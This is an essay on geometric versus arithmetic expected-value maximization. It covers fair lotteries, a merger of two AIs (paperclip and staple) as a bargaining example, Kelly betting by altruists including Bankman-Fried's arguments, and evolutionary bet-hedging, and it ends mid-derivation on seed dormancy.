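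A coin flip can beat both of its outcomes even without the zeros in this example. Suppose two lotteries have the same positive score, and some parties disagree about which is better. As we shift probability from one lottery to the other, each party's expected utility changes linearly. The logarithm of the score is a weighted sum of the logarithms of these utilities, and the logarithm curves downward, so a coin flip between the lotteries scores higher than either one.

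### Fair lotteries

The economist Peter Diamond defended this preference in 1967, in a criticism of Harsanyi. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes his example, in which a government must give one indivisible good to one of two identical people. If the government doesn't mind who gets it, independence requires it to be indifferent between flipping a coin and giving the good to the first person outright, because the flip only replaces half the probability of one outcome with an equally good outcome. Yet many people think the flip is better, because it gives both people a chance.

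The two sides may be describing the options differently. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, point out that if we list only who ends up with the good, the flip always leads to an outcome as good as the alternatives. If we also list people's chances, the flip gives each person a half chance, while each alternative gives one person the good for certain. Preferring the flip makes sense if a half chance of getting a good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. A geometric maximizer values chances this way, since raising a patient's chance of a kidney from a quarter to a half adds as much to the logarithm of that chance as raising it from a half to certainty.

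Not every reason for drawing lots supports preferring a coin flip to each of its outcomes. Epstein and Segal mention the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge thought the crew should have drawn lots, partly because people with equal rights should be on an equal footing, and partly because a lottery prevents favoritism. A utilitarian can accept the second reason, since officials who use their own discretion may choose badly, but only the first reason makes a flip better than an impartial official's choice.

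One objection is that if a flip is fairer than a decision, we should flip again whenever the coin chooses someone, and so never hand over the kidney. Epstein and Segal answer that the patients no longer have equal claims after the first flip, because the loser has already had a chance. If we plan to accept the first result, each patient's overall chance is a half, and the product of their chances is 0.25. If we plan to flip again whenever the first patient wins, their chances become a quarter and three quarters, and the product falls to 0.1875. But this answer requires us to keep counting the 50% chance that the second patient would win the first flip, even after the first patient has won it.

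Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature", which has already distributed health and talent at random. Epstein and Segal reply that if nature's lottery gave everyone a fair chance, another lottery might make things worse. But their theory doesn't determine when we should start counting people's chances. If we start before birth, we might have no reason to flip a coin for the kidney.

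### Two AIs that want to merge

Artificial agents might face the same problem when they combine. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) imagines one AI that gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and another with the same preference for staples. Dividing the universe equally would satisfy neither, and a war might destroy too much for either to succeed. They could instead build a joint successor and give it all their resources.

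Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI could merge into a successor that would have a 95 percent chance of success if it made paperclips and a 94 percent chance if it made staples. If the successor maximized the sum of the two utilities, it would always make paperclips. The staple AI would know this in advance and refuse to merge. A successor that maximized the product would flip a fair coin to decide which to make, giving the paperclip AI a 47.5 percent chance of success and the staple AI a 47 percent chance, which both might accept. Dai concluded that we shouldn't expect AIs to follow standard decision theory if they have to represent several parties.

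A commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested a simpler solution, in which the AIs would flip the coin first and then build an ordinary expected-utility maximizer with the winning goal. This gives both founders the same chances, and the new AI doesn't prefer a coin flip to each of its outcomes. However, the founders as a pair would still prefer the flip to either successor, so the solution moves the unusual preference to before the merger.

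Dai's second example concerns beliefs. Two AIs find a locked safe and can try combinations the next day for a dollar per try. Both value the contents at 3 units and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90 percent sure of a different combination, so it expects 2.7 units from trying its own. If they merge into an AI that averages their beliefs, it will give each combination a 45 percent chance. It will then value a try at only 1.35 units and leave the safe alone, so both AIs would rather stay separate. This example involves no coin flip, but the cause is similar. Averaging two agents into one can lead to a choice that both of them reject.

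### Atlanta, Boston or California

A group can violate the independence axiom without deliberately flipping a coin. In Garrabrant's example, Alice and Bob are a married couple deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob has an 80 percent chance of a job offer in California, where he could try to save the world, and they will move there if he gets it. They have to decide where to go if he doesn't.

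Garrabrant gives no numbers, but we can suppose that Alice values Atlanta at 3 and Boston and California at 2 each, while Bob values Atlanta at 1, Boston at 2 and California at 10. Dividing every value by 10 would fit them into the definition's range without changing any ranking. Alice and Bob have equal weight.

| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
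| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.4 | 16.8 |

If California were not a possibility, the couple would choose Boston. With an 80 percent chance of California, Bob expects to do so well that they choose Atlanta as the fallback. This reversal violates independence, because both plans include the same 80 percent chance of California. If $p$ is the probability of the offer, the Atlanta plan's product exceeds the Boston plan's by $(9p-1)(1-p)$, so the couple switches to Atlanta once $p$ is above one in nine.

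### Can someone exploit them?

The usual argument for independence is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Suppose Alice and Bob choose the plan with Atlanta as the fallback, and the offer doesn't come. Someone then proposes to let them switch to Boston for a penny. If they now consider only the two cities, they prefer Boston and pay. But they could have chosen the plan with Boston as the fallback for free at the start.

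A couple who knew about the second offer might avoid this trap by planning ahead. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) has a version that also works on people with foresight. Applied to Alice and Bob, it goes as follows:

1. They hold the plan with Atlanta as the fallback. An exploiter offers to make the plan binding for a small fee.
2. If they refuse and Bob gets no job offer, the exploiter will let them switch from Atlanta to Boston for free.
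3. They predict that they would switch, since Boston scores 4 and Atlanta 3. Refusing the first offer therefore amounts to choosing the plan with Boston, which scores 16.8.
4. The binding plan scores 18.04 before the fee, so they pay. They would each give up as much as 0.12 units of utility.

They could have had the same plan without paying by refusing both offers. They also lose the fee whether or not Bob gets the job.

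The third step assumes that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Garrabrant rejects this assumption. He describes the couple as updateless: after learning that there is no offer, they keep to the plan that was best before they knew. If $a$ and $b$ are Alice's and Bob's utilities from the city they now choose, they still maximize

$$(0.8 \times 2 + 0.2a)\,(0.8 \times 10 + 0.2b).$$

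Multiplying each factor by 5 turns this into $(8 + a)(40 + b)$, which is 451 for Atlanta and 420 for Boston. They would refuse the free switch, so they have no reason to pay for a binding plan, and the exploiter gets nothing.

Garrabrant extends this to people who never made a plan. Suppose Bob had received the offer and the couple had decided to go, but the employer's money disappeared overnight. They might now choose Atlanta, reasoning that they would have chosen it if they had considered the possibility beforehand.

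### The cost of being updateless

To make this choice, they have to remember how likely California was and how much Bob would have liked it. If they come to think the chance was only 5 percent, they should move to Boston instead. Another couple with the same tastes and the same choice of two houses, but for whom California was never a possibility, should also move to Boston.

Gustafsson thinks such a history is irrelevant. He examines six accounts of how someone might stick to a plan, and rejects them all as answers to exploitation arguments. If Alice and Bob jointly prefer Boston when the time comes, it is irrational for them to choose Atlanta. If they avoid this by changing their preferences when they make the plan, they seem to concede that something was wrong with the original ones. And if they value keeping to the plan for its own sake, they are treating a past decision as a reason when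 it no longer serves its purpose, much as people do when they continue a project because of money they have already spent.

The updateless couple can answer the first two points by denying that they ever preferred Boston in this situation. On the third, their reason is fairness to Alice rather than loyalty to the plan, since Bob had a good chance of getting what he most wanted. Gustafsson would reply that a chance Bob has already lost no longer matters. The exploitation argument shows that people who violate independence must either keep counting lost chances or risk paying for nothing, but it doesn't show that lost chances shouldn't count, so it can't settle this disagreement.

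Counting outcomes that didn't happen can lead to choices that look unfair afterward. Epstein and Segal give an example with one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to either of two people, one unit of money is worth 2, and both units are worth 3. The plan with the highest product of expected utilities is to flip a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that both expect 7. If the first person wins the health, the plan gives them 12 and 2. Giving the loser all the money would instead leave them with 10 and 3, raising the product from 24 to 30. But if we also count the other result of the flip, and leave the plan unchanged there, keeping to the plan is still better, with a product of 49 against 45. An updateless group therefore gives half the money to the person who has already won the health.

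Garrabrant has other reasons to favor updateless agents. Suppose someone will flip a fair coin and give you a million dollars after heads, but only if they predict that you would pay them 50 dollars after tails. Before the flip, you would want to be the kind of person who pays. He argues that agents able to modify themselves would tend to become updateless for reasons like this. But an updateless agent who maximizes expected utility would pay too, so being updateless removes a reason to accept independence without giving a reason to reject it. An expected-utility maximizer also has an advantage in the couple's case, since it can keep to its plan without remembering what else might have happened.

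### A sequence that is worse for everyone

A geometric maximizer who doesn't count lost chances can do badly even when no one is exploiting them. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, proves this for every rule that adds up a strictly concave function of each person's expected well-being, which gives extra importance to people who expect less. The logarithm is strictly concave, so the proof also covers maximizing the equally weighted product of people's expected well-being.

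In a numerical version of his example, we flip a fair coin, then choose between two ways of treating Carol and Dan. One gives each of them 4 units whatever the result. The other gives Carol 7 and Dan 2 after heads, or Carol 2 and Dan 7 after tails. Someone who considers only what can still happen picks the equal division after either result, because the product $4 \times 4 = 16$ is more than $7 \times 2 = 14$. Before the flip, Carol and Dan then each expect 4 units, but they would each expect 4.5 if we were going to pick the unequal division after either result.

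| Plan | Carol expects | Dan expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division after both results | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unequal division after heads only | 5.5 | 3 | 16.5 |
| Unequal division after both results | 4.5 | 4.5 | 20.25 |

An updateless geometric maximizer avoids the problem by choosing the last plan and keeping to it. Gustafsson raises two objections to this solution. The first is that we have to choose a moment from which to calculate people's expectations, and any choice seems arbitrary. We can't use each agent's first decision, because Carol might make the choice after heads and Dan the one after tails. Each would then calculate expectations from after the flip, and they would again end up with 4 units each. If we start from the beginning of time, we need expectations for people who might never have been born, and it is doubtful that they have any.

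His second objection is that after heads, following the plan means knowingly taking 2 units from Dan to give 3 to Carol, who ends up far better off. This is awkward for someone who thinks that helping the worse off matters more. It is less of a problem for someone who sees the product as a bargain, since Dan would have agreed to the plan before the flip. But both views face the problem of the starting point. Alice and Bob have an obvious starting point if they discuss the job offer together. If they never discussed it, they could as easily start from their wedding day, and all their other luck since then would count too.

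### Harsanyi's theorem

Several commenters on Garrabrant's post thought that Harsanyi had settled the question in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that each person satisfies the VNM axioms, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. He showed that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Roughly, the third assumption makes the group's expected utility depend only on its members' expected utilities. The VNM axioms make the group's and the members' expected utilities linear in a lottery's probabilities, so the dependence must be a weighted sum.

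No weighted sum can reproduce the couple's preferences. If Bob's weight is 1 and Alice's is $w$, they prefer Boston to Atlanta only when $2w + 2$ is greater than $3w + 1$, which means $w$ is less than 1. But to prefer Atlanta as the fallback, they need a $w$ greater than 1, because the chance of California is the same in both plans and can't affect the comparison.

The theorem is circular as an argument for independence, though, because it assumes that the group satisfies independence, which Diamond's example was meant to challenge. Epstein and Segal replace independence with a weaker condition: if two lotteries tie, mixing them 1 to 2 is exactly as good as mixing them 2 to 1, and likewise for any other proportions. They also require the group to prefer a coin flip between two tied lotteries to either one when people disagree about them, which conflicts with independence. Harsanyi does show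 that a group can't have this preference, respect its members' unanimous indifference and also satisfy the VNM axioms.

If the couple is updateless, the two sides differ less in practice than they seem to. The proof from the veil of ignorance showed that the option with the highest product also has the highest sum if the utilities are rescaled in the right way. For Alice and Bob, we divide her utilities by 2.2 and his by 8.2, their expected utilities under the best plan. The total is then 2.13 for California, 1.49 for Atlanta and 1.15 for Boston. Someone who maximized this sum would go to California if possible and otherwise to Atlanta, without needing to think about lost chances again.

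An updateless couple that planned its whole life in this way would therefore act like an expected-utility maximizer, except when options tied on the rescaled sum. For instance, the sum is the same whoever gets the kidney, and only the product favors the flip. The couple would still violate independence in its preferences between plans, because a different chance of California would have led to different scales. But an observer who saw the couple carry out only one plan might never notice the violation.

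### Putting the lost chance into the outcome

One commenter wanted to keep expected utility by describing the outcomes in more detail. Moving to Atlanta after failing to get the job would be a different outcome from moving there when there was never a job. The couple could then value the two differently without violating any axiom.

The outcome would have to include the chance of an offer, however, and not just whether Bob got one. The couple's fallback is Atlanta if the chance was 80 percent and Boston if it was 5 percent, even though Bob gets no offer in either case. One outcome would then be "Atlanta, after an 80 percent chance of California". Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to include chances in the outcomes or to drop the axiom.

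If we allow every such distinction, independence no longer rules out any preferences. Gustafsson makes this point in *Money-Pump Arguments* and allows us to distinguish two outcomes only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. But then we still have to decide whether it is rational to care about a lost chance.

Redescribing the outcomes also weakens the exploitation argument, which needs the same outcome to appear in different parts of the story. The blog post *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* suggests that such an argument may work only for people who care about things like money, which are the same however they were obtained. The author hopes to extend the argument by testing decision rules on someone who wants only money, then choosing the simplest rule that passes. Even so, the post acknowledges that expected utility would give a rule for ranking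 ordinary lotteries only to people who don't care about fairness and similar matters. It would not give one to Alice and Bob, because they care about fairness.

### Insurance and other compensation

Another commenter suggested that Bob could promise to compensate Alice if they ended up in Boston, which might be better for both than going to Atlanta. Suppose Bob can help Alice in ways that give her 2 units for every unit he gives up. If they move to Boston and he gives up half a unit, she has 3 and he has 1.5, so she does as well as in Atlanta and he does better.

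Garrabrant agreed that if the couple could transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, they should maximize the sum at that rate and then compensate each other. He chose the example of deciding where to spend a lifetime because compensation for it might be inefficient. If Bob had to give up 2 units to raise Alice's utility by 1, he would have nothing left after giving her the equivalent of Atlanta. The objection reduces the number of cases like the couple's but doesn't rule them all out. It is also weak in Diamond's case, where the good is indivisible and may be something like a kidney, for which money is a poor substitute.

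### Does a couple have preferences?

The same commenter doubted that a couple has preferences at all. He or she saw the product as a procedure for making joint decisions, and argued that calling it a kind of rationality makes people wrongly think it competes with the VNM axioms. Garrabrant asked why Bob can have preferences if the couple can't. He used a couple as his example because the claim to fairness is easier to see, but he thinks an individual can reasonably treat their own conflicting desires the same way.

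Whether we call choosing the coin flip a preference or a procedure matters little for Alice and Bob. They have to live somewhere, and maximizing the product of their utilities leads to the same choice either way. The distinction matters more when we apply the argument to one person. The patient who doesn't get the kidney can complain if nobody gave them a chance at it, and the staple AI can refuse to merge. It is less clear that someone who chooses to live near family is being unfair to their own wish to live by the sea. Someone torn between the two might well flip a coin, but perhaps only because they can't decide, and not because the flip is better than either home.

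## Do huge stakes, little time or long odds favour plain expected value?

Garrabrant's closing post lists four reasons LessWrong readers had drifted toward arithmetic maximization. One is the case for utility functions, discussed above. The others are that people's own stakes are tiny compared with the total they care about, that little time may be left, and that they will probably fail unless they get lucky.

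Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a famous advocate of the argument about tiny stakes. He was a leading donor in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. He said he would give away nearly all of his fortune and argued publicly that this justified bigger risks than a Kelly bettor would take.

### Bankman-Fried's two arguments

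*On Kelly and altruism*, a post on LessWrong, examines a Twitter thread in which Bankman-Fried imagined having 100,000 dollars and one chance at a bet that wins 10 percent of the time and pays 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly stake is about 10,000 dollars, but he said he would risk more like 50,000, because he planned to donate the money and the world's problems are so large. He wrote that if your wealth $W$ is far below a trillion dollars, maximizing the expected value of $\log(W + 10^{12})$ is very similar to maximizing expected $W$. He would hold back half only so that he could keep betting if he lost.

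He went further in two interviews. In one with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours (2022), the host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that gambling 10 billion dollars on an even chance of 20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist, who should be much more open to such gambles. Bankman-Fried answered, "Completely agree." In the other, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would play a game with a 51 percent chance of doubling the Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying everything, and keep playing. Cowen thought this would end in certain ruin. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". After ten rounds, there would be a one in 840 chance of 1,024 Earths and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1.22 Earths.

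A geometric maximizer could accept the thread's argument that the logarithm of a huge total is almost a straight line over a small range. This argument can't justify accepting the Earth game, where the stake is the entire total. To accept that game, you have to value Earths linearly.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. Garrabrant had wanted for months to write his series, partly so that effective altruists would feel less guilty about having fun, and had planned to work on it in December. The collapse convinced him that effective altruists needed it sooner, and he wrote most of it in a week. He published the post on Kelly betting on November 22.

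The collapse isn't a test of either rule, because people who bet sensibly can still lose and we don't know what odds Bankman-Fried thought he faced. He was also risking other people's money, which neither rule gives anyone a right to do. In *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, Wiblin wrote that, if the news reports were accurate, this "was not just a coin flip that came up tails" but immoral and perhaps criminal. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, quotes a report that the judge at the sentencing mentioned Bankman-Fried's willingness to flip a coin for life on Earth and said that the customers' funds were not his to use.

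### Adding to a vast total

Suppose you have 100 dollars and can bet on the coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, at even money. If you geometrically maximize your own wealth, you stake 20 dollars. But suppose the money will go into a charitable pool to which others have given a million dollars, and you geometrically maximize the pool. If you stake $s$ dollars, its geometric expectation is

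$$(1{,}000{,}100 + s)^{0.6}\,(1{,}000{,}100 - s)^{0.4}.$$

This peaks when $s$ is 20 percent of the pool, or about 200,000 dollars. You have only 100 dollars, so you should stake all of it. The pool's geometric expectation is then only half a cent below its arithmetic expectation. You should stake everything whenever other people contribute at least 400 dollars, because your 100 dollars is then at most 20 percent of the total.

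Garrabrant gives the example of someone who wants to geometrically maximize the number of paperclips across all branches of a quantum multiverse, but can affect only one branch. The paperclips in the other branches act like the million dollars, so this person should arithmetically maximize the paperclips in their own branch.

### Ten thousand donors and one coin

Now suppose the million dollars belongs to 10,000 donors with 100 dollars each, who all reason this way. If they all stake everything on the same flip, the pool either doubles or disappears. To geometrically maximize the pool, they should each stake 20 dollars, as if each were betting alone.

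If each donor bets on a separate coin, about 6,000 of them will win. If they all stake everything, the pool will end up near 1.2 million dollars, usually within about 10,000 dollars. The table shows the best stake when the donors split equally among different numbers of independent coins.

| Independent coins | Best stake per donor | Expected size of pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.04 million |
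| 2 | 38 | 1.08 million |
| 5 | 83 | 1.17 million |
| 10 | 99.9 | 1.20 million |
| 10,000 | almost exactly 100 | 1.20 million |

The stake never quite reaches 100, because every coin could land tails, and an empty pool would make the geometric expectation zero. Ten coins are enough to make the arithmetic answer nearly right for a favorable bet like this one.

Garrabrant's main reply is that the argument combines caring about a large total with controlling only a small part of it. If the other donors think as you do, you are partly deciding for them too, so you can't treat their money as fixed. He thinks this applies to effective altruists, who make many closely correlated decisions. But he concedes that similar decisions aren't enough. If the outcomes are independent, as in the last row, even someone who chose for all 10,000 donors should come close to maximizing plain expected value.

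You can also reach a cautious answer without assuming that your choice affects anyone else's. If the others each stake 50 dollars on heads, the pool will be about 1.5 million after heads and 0.5 million after tails. An extra dollar then raises the logarithm of the pool three times as much after tails as after heads, while heads is only 1.5 times as likely, so the better bet for your 100 dollars is tails. If the others each stake 20 dollars, the two effects cancel and your bet hardly matters.

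*Against much financial risk tolerance*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the general version of this advice, that a small donor should try to bring everyone's combined investments closer to the ideal. In its example, a billionaire whose ideal portfolio is 60 percent stocks divides the money among 1,000 managers. If 999 of them hold 60 percent in stocks, the last shouldn't put everything into stocks just because her share is small. But if a small donor can bet at even money on a slightly favorable coin, and no one else can bet on it, the donor should typically stake everything. Founding a company is partly like betting on that coin, since a company can fail for reasons of its own, and partly like holding stocks, since many companies fail together in a bad year.

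Donors' fortunes tend to rise and fall together. Tomasik (2013) cites figures for 2008–2009, when the stock market fell by 38 percent, donations to Yale by 28 percent and individual donations to MIT by 32 percent. *Against much financial risk tolerance* points out that FTX failed in the same year that the whole cryptocurrency market crashed and Meta and Asana lost most of their value. Dustin Moskovitz, effective altruism's other leading donor, made his fortune from those two companies. Donors who hold their wealth in a single AI company now face a similar risk. *Most donors get risk wrong* warns them that semiconductor and AI hardware stocks lost more than a trillion dollars in July 2026.

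Paul Christiano had made the point about shared risk in 2013, in *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*. He still concluded that altruists should favor risky investments, because stocks had historically had very good returns for their risk and he suspected that other altruists invested too cautiously. So when altruists' risks are correlated, being a small donor isn't enough to justify risk neutrality, but the correlation doesn't determine how much risk the whole pool should take.

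Garrabrant also replies that anyone who cares about the total number of paperclips across branches has already chosen to add. You could instead care about the branches geometrically, and then the argument doesn't apply. This reply seems fair for branches that can't share anything, but it is less persuasive for donors, since a bed net does the same good whoever paid for it.

### How large is the pool?

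*On Kelly and altruism* argues that the relevant number is how much money other donors have, not the scale of the world's problems, which is roughly what Bankman-Fried's trillion dollars represented. Suppose a problem would cost a trillion dollars to solve, but other donors have only a million for it, and you can bet at even money on a coin that wins 75 percent of the time. The Kelly stake is then half of the combined pool of your money and theirs, whatever the problem would cost to solve. With 100,000 dollars, you would stake all of it, because half of the 1.1 million pool is more than you have. With 10 million, you would stake 5.5 million.

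It could matter if the good done didn't grow as the logarithm of the money spent. Commenting on *Against much financial risk tolerance*, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy reported an estimate that, for charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, each 10 percent increase in annual spending lowers the value of a further dollar by about 3.8 percent. That is a curvature of 0.38, where plain expected value assumes 0 and a logarithm assumes 1. The post itself cites a very rough estimate of at least 1 and perhaps over 3. If you controlled the whole pool and could bet on the 60 percent coin, the best stake would be 49 percent of the pool at a curvature of 0.38, 20 percent at 1, and 7 percent at 3.

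The two sides disagree partly about what else changes in a bad year. The post argues that the lower estimate wrongly holds other spending fixed, since governments and poor people also have less to spend when the economy does badly. The researcher answered that government budgets, foreign aid and subsistence farming don't follow financial markets closely from year to year. None of these estimates supports risking everything when your money makes up most of the pool.

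When Wiblin released the interview, he wrote that it was "totally rational" to prefer a 10 percent chance of donating $15 billion to donating $1 billion for certain. After the collapse, he said he would lean toward the certain billion, though he would still take a 10 percent chance of $15 million over a certain million. If we measure the good done by the logarithm of total funding, the gamble on $15 billion is better only if other donors provide more than about $11.5 billion. Wiblin thought that $15 billion would multiply the resources for Bankman-Fried's favorite causes by between two and five. That implies other donors provide roughly $4 billion to $15 billion, so either choice could be better by this measure.

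Losing everything can also be worse than never having had the money. Wiblin points out that people build organizations and careers around a foundation's expected support, and its sudden failure can leave their work half finished. A calculation that values a failed bet at zero omits this harm.

### Few rounds left

Kelly's long-run argument matters little to someone who has one bet left. A person who stakes everything on the 60 percent coin beats a Kelly bettor 60 percent of the time on one flip and 36 percent of the time over two. Someone who overbets by less can stay ahead for much longer. A person who stakes 30 percent of their wealth each time, instead of Kelly's 20, is still ahead of the Kelly bettor about 30 percent of the time after 100 flips and about 5 percent of the time after 1,000.

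Other geometric habits also lose their purpose when little time is left. Exploration is useless if you have no time to apply what you learn, and people who cooperate in a repeated game often betray each other near the end. Garrabrant adds that the world doesn't have to end for this to apply. If one approaching event will largely determine how good the future is, you might treat it as the last round.

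He first replies that his argument from possible selves covers even a single bet, but this helps only if you accept that a possible self owns a share of your money. He also warns against changing strategy in the last round, because you are probably better at the strategy you have practiced all your life. This is sensible advice for someone acting on instinct, but it depends on our instincts being geometric, and it is weak when the calculation is easy. If you get one guess at the color of the ball in the sealed box, the likelier color is the best guess, whatever your habits are.

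The arithmetic side, then, seems right about exploration in the last round. Tomasik similarly recommends that donors spread money over several new charities if the results will guide later gifts, but he sees less reason to do so if they can only "give and hope it works".

### When failure is likely

When the bets are in your favor, a distant goal justifies staking a large share of your money mainly if time is short. Suppose you have 100 dollars and need 200 by tonight. If you can bet on only one flip of the 60 percent coin, staking 20 dollars can't bring you to 200, while staking everything gives you a 60 percent chance. With unlimited flips, you could stake a dollar at a time, and the chance of going broke before you reached 200 would be less than one in $10^{17}$.

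Success here is all or nothing, so every plan that might fail has a geometric expectation of zero. To choose between such plans, you need to maximize the probability of success, which is an arithmetic expectation.

Many of Garrabrant's readers thought that humanity would probably be destroyed, and that their best hope was to assume they would be lucky. Garrabrant points to a different attitude in an essay by the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed measuring progress by the logarithm of the odds of survival. Someone who maximized the expected value of this measure would turn down some gambles that improve our overall chance of survival. Suppose that chance is 1 percent, and a project is equally likely to change it to 0.1 percent or 2.5 percent. The project lowers the expected logarithm of the odds but raises the overall chance of survival to 1.3 percent. If survival is all that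 matters, it is hard to see why we should turn the project down.

Garrabrant's own reply is more convincing. If your view of the world implies that we are almost certainly doomed, our best hope may be that you are wrong, and in that case we don't want you taking large risks on everyone's behalf. Suppose you are 90 percent sure that the chance of survival is 1 percent, and that a drastic plan would raise it to 3 percent. If you are wrong, the chance of survival is 90 percent, and the plan would lower it to 50 percent. Overall, the plan reduces the chance of survival from 9.9 percent to 7.7 percent.

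This reply is an ordinary expected-value calculation that includes the possibility of being wrong, so it doesn't require multiplying anything. It would favor going ahead if the plan would lose less than 18 percentage points in the case where you are mistaken.

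## Did evolution favour geometric maximizers?

Garrabrant suspects that people are inclined toward geometric rationality because natural selection rewarded it. He notes that Kelly bettors almost surely end up with all the money in the long run, that people tend to avoid risk, and that they often guess each outcome in proportion to its probability. He thinks the question should be settled empirically and admits that he hasn't studied the data closely. The data support him fairly well for lineages that face the same good and bad years, but much less well for individuals.

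### Shared and independent risk

Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and a type of plant doubles in number in good years and halves in bad ones. Its yearly growth factor has an arithmetic mean of 1.25. The geometric mean, which biologists call geometric mean fitness, is only 1, because a good year and a bad year cancel out. A rival type grows by a factor of 1.1 every year. After ten good years and ten bad ones, the first type is back at its original number and the rival has grown almost sevenfold. After 100 years, the first type has only about a 10 percent chance of being ahead.

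The type that maximizes expected offspring still has the larger expected population, because of a few very lucky histories. Paul Samuelson objected to Kelly betting because a bettor may care about such histories. His objection doesn't apply here, because we are asking which type will probably be around, and natural selection has no risk preferences.

The result changes if luck strikes each plant separately. In a large population, about half the plants then double and half leave half as many descendants, so the type reliably grows by about 1.25 a year and beats its rival. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, derive both cases. (This Samuelson is Larry, not Paul.) With independent risk, long-run growth is the logarithm of the average number of offspring. With shared risk, it is the average of the logarithm. If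 $P(k)$ is the probability of a year of kind $k$, and $P(x \mid k)$ is an individual's chance of having $x$ offspring in such a year, selection favors the type with the highest

$$\prod_k \Big(\sum_x P(x \mid k)\,x\Big)^{P(k)}.$$

This is an arithmetic expectation inside a geometric one, the same form that Garrabrant uses for groups. In biology, though, the facts determine where the arithmetic part ends and the geometric part begins, because individuals' separate luck adds up within a generation, while the luck they share multiplies across generations.

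A simulation in *The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics* (Collins, 2024) shows how easily independent risk averages out. Cautious individuals always have one offspring, while risk-takers have an even chance of averaging 0.6 or 1.5, which gives an arithmetic mean of 1.05 and a geometric mean of about 0.95. When each individual got its own coin flip, the risk-takers grew in number by nearly 5 percent per generation while the cautious population stayed constant. In 10,000 runs that began with a single risk-taker, its descendants died out or failed to spread about 70 percent of the time and multiplied in the rest. If all the risk-takers had shared each flip, they would almost surely have died out eventually.

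### A geometric type needn't have geometric members

The type that always grows by a factor of 1.1 can also lose to a type that mixes the two strategies. Suppose the genes of a third type make each member take the double-or-halve risk with a probability of 31 percent and play safe otherwise. This type's population changes by a factor of about 1.375 in a good year and about 0.917 in a bad year.

| Type | Long-run growth, shared risk | Long-run growth, independent risk |
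|---|---|---|
| Always takes the risk | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Always plays safe | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Takes the risk 31 percent of the time | 1.123 | 1.146 |

When members of a population share the same risk, the mixture does best. We calculate the best mixture exactly as we would a Kelly stake, with members of the population in place of dollars.

Heller and Nehama, in *Evolutionary foundation for heterogeneity in risk aversion*, show that a population can also reach the best mixture if its members differ in how much they dislike risk. The boldest would give up the risk only for a sure growth factor of at least its arithmetic mean, which is 1.25 here, while the most cautious would accept its harmonic mean, 0.8. Between those two numbers, the choice depends on the individual's attitude to risk. So when a population can vary like this, selection for geometric mean fitness favors a mix of individuals,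 many of whom look too bold or too timid when judged alone, rather than a population in which each individual geometrically maximizes.

Biologists use the term bet-hedging for a strategy that lowers a type's arithmetic mean fitness but raises its geometric mean fitness by reducing variation. *Short-term insurance versus long-term bet-hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* distinguishes conservative from diversifying bet-hedging. Always playing safe is an example of the conservative form, and the mixture is an example of the diversifying form.

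### Rates or factors?

Economists have disagreed about whether selection makes organisms more wary of shared risks than of individual ones. Arthur Robson argued in 1996 that it does. Robatto and Szentes, in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (2017), modeled births and deaths as continuous and found that selection produces the same attitude to both kinds of risk when the shared risk affects birth and death rates. Selection produces extra caution about shared risks only when they are sudden disasters that kill part of the population at once.

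Robson and Samuelson explain that the two results agree about every gamble but compare it with different safe alternatives. A population that is equally likely to double or halve has a continuous growth rate of about plus or minus 69 percent a year. These rates average zero, and a population with a steady growth rate of zero does equally well in the long run. The growth factors, 2 and 1/2, average 1.25, and a population that multiplied by 1.25 every year would do far better. Whether the shared risk seems to be a disadvantage depends on which of these steady populations we compare it with.

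For animals that need time to mature, the answer also depends on age. If fertility is zero until some age and then fluctuates for everyone together, the population grows more slowly than it would if fertility stayed at its average, because the delay before breeding acts like the gap between generations. In Robson and Samuelson's fuller model, where shared changes in fertility are rare, such changes speed up growth if they affect the young and slow it if they affect the old. Their model predicts that people should seek shared risks to income in youth and avoid them later, perhaps by moving out of the stock market. Geometric maximization with a fixed attitude to risk wouldn't predict that reversal.

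### Seeds that wait

The classic case of bet-hedging is a seed that doesn't sprout even when conditions seem good. Dan Cohen worked out the mathematics in 1966. Suppose a fraction $g$ of an annual plant's seeds germinate each year. In a good year, which has probability $p$, each of them yields $Y$ new seeds. In a bad year, they all die without reproducing. A dormant seed survives until the next year with probability $s$. The stock of seeds grows by a factor of $gY + (1-g)s$ in good years and $(1-g)s$ in bad ones, so the logarithm of geometric mean fitness is

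$$p\ln\big(gY + (1-g)s\big) + (1-p)\ln\big((1-g)s\big).$$

Setting its slope in $g$ to zero gives

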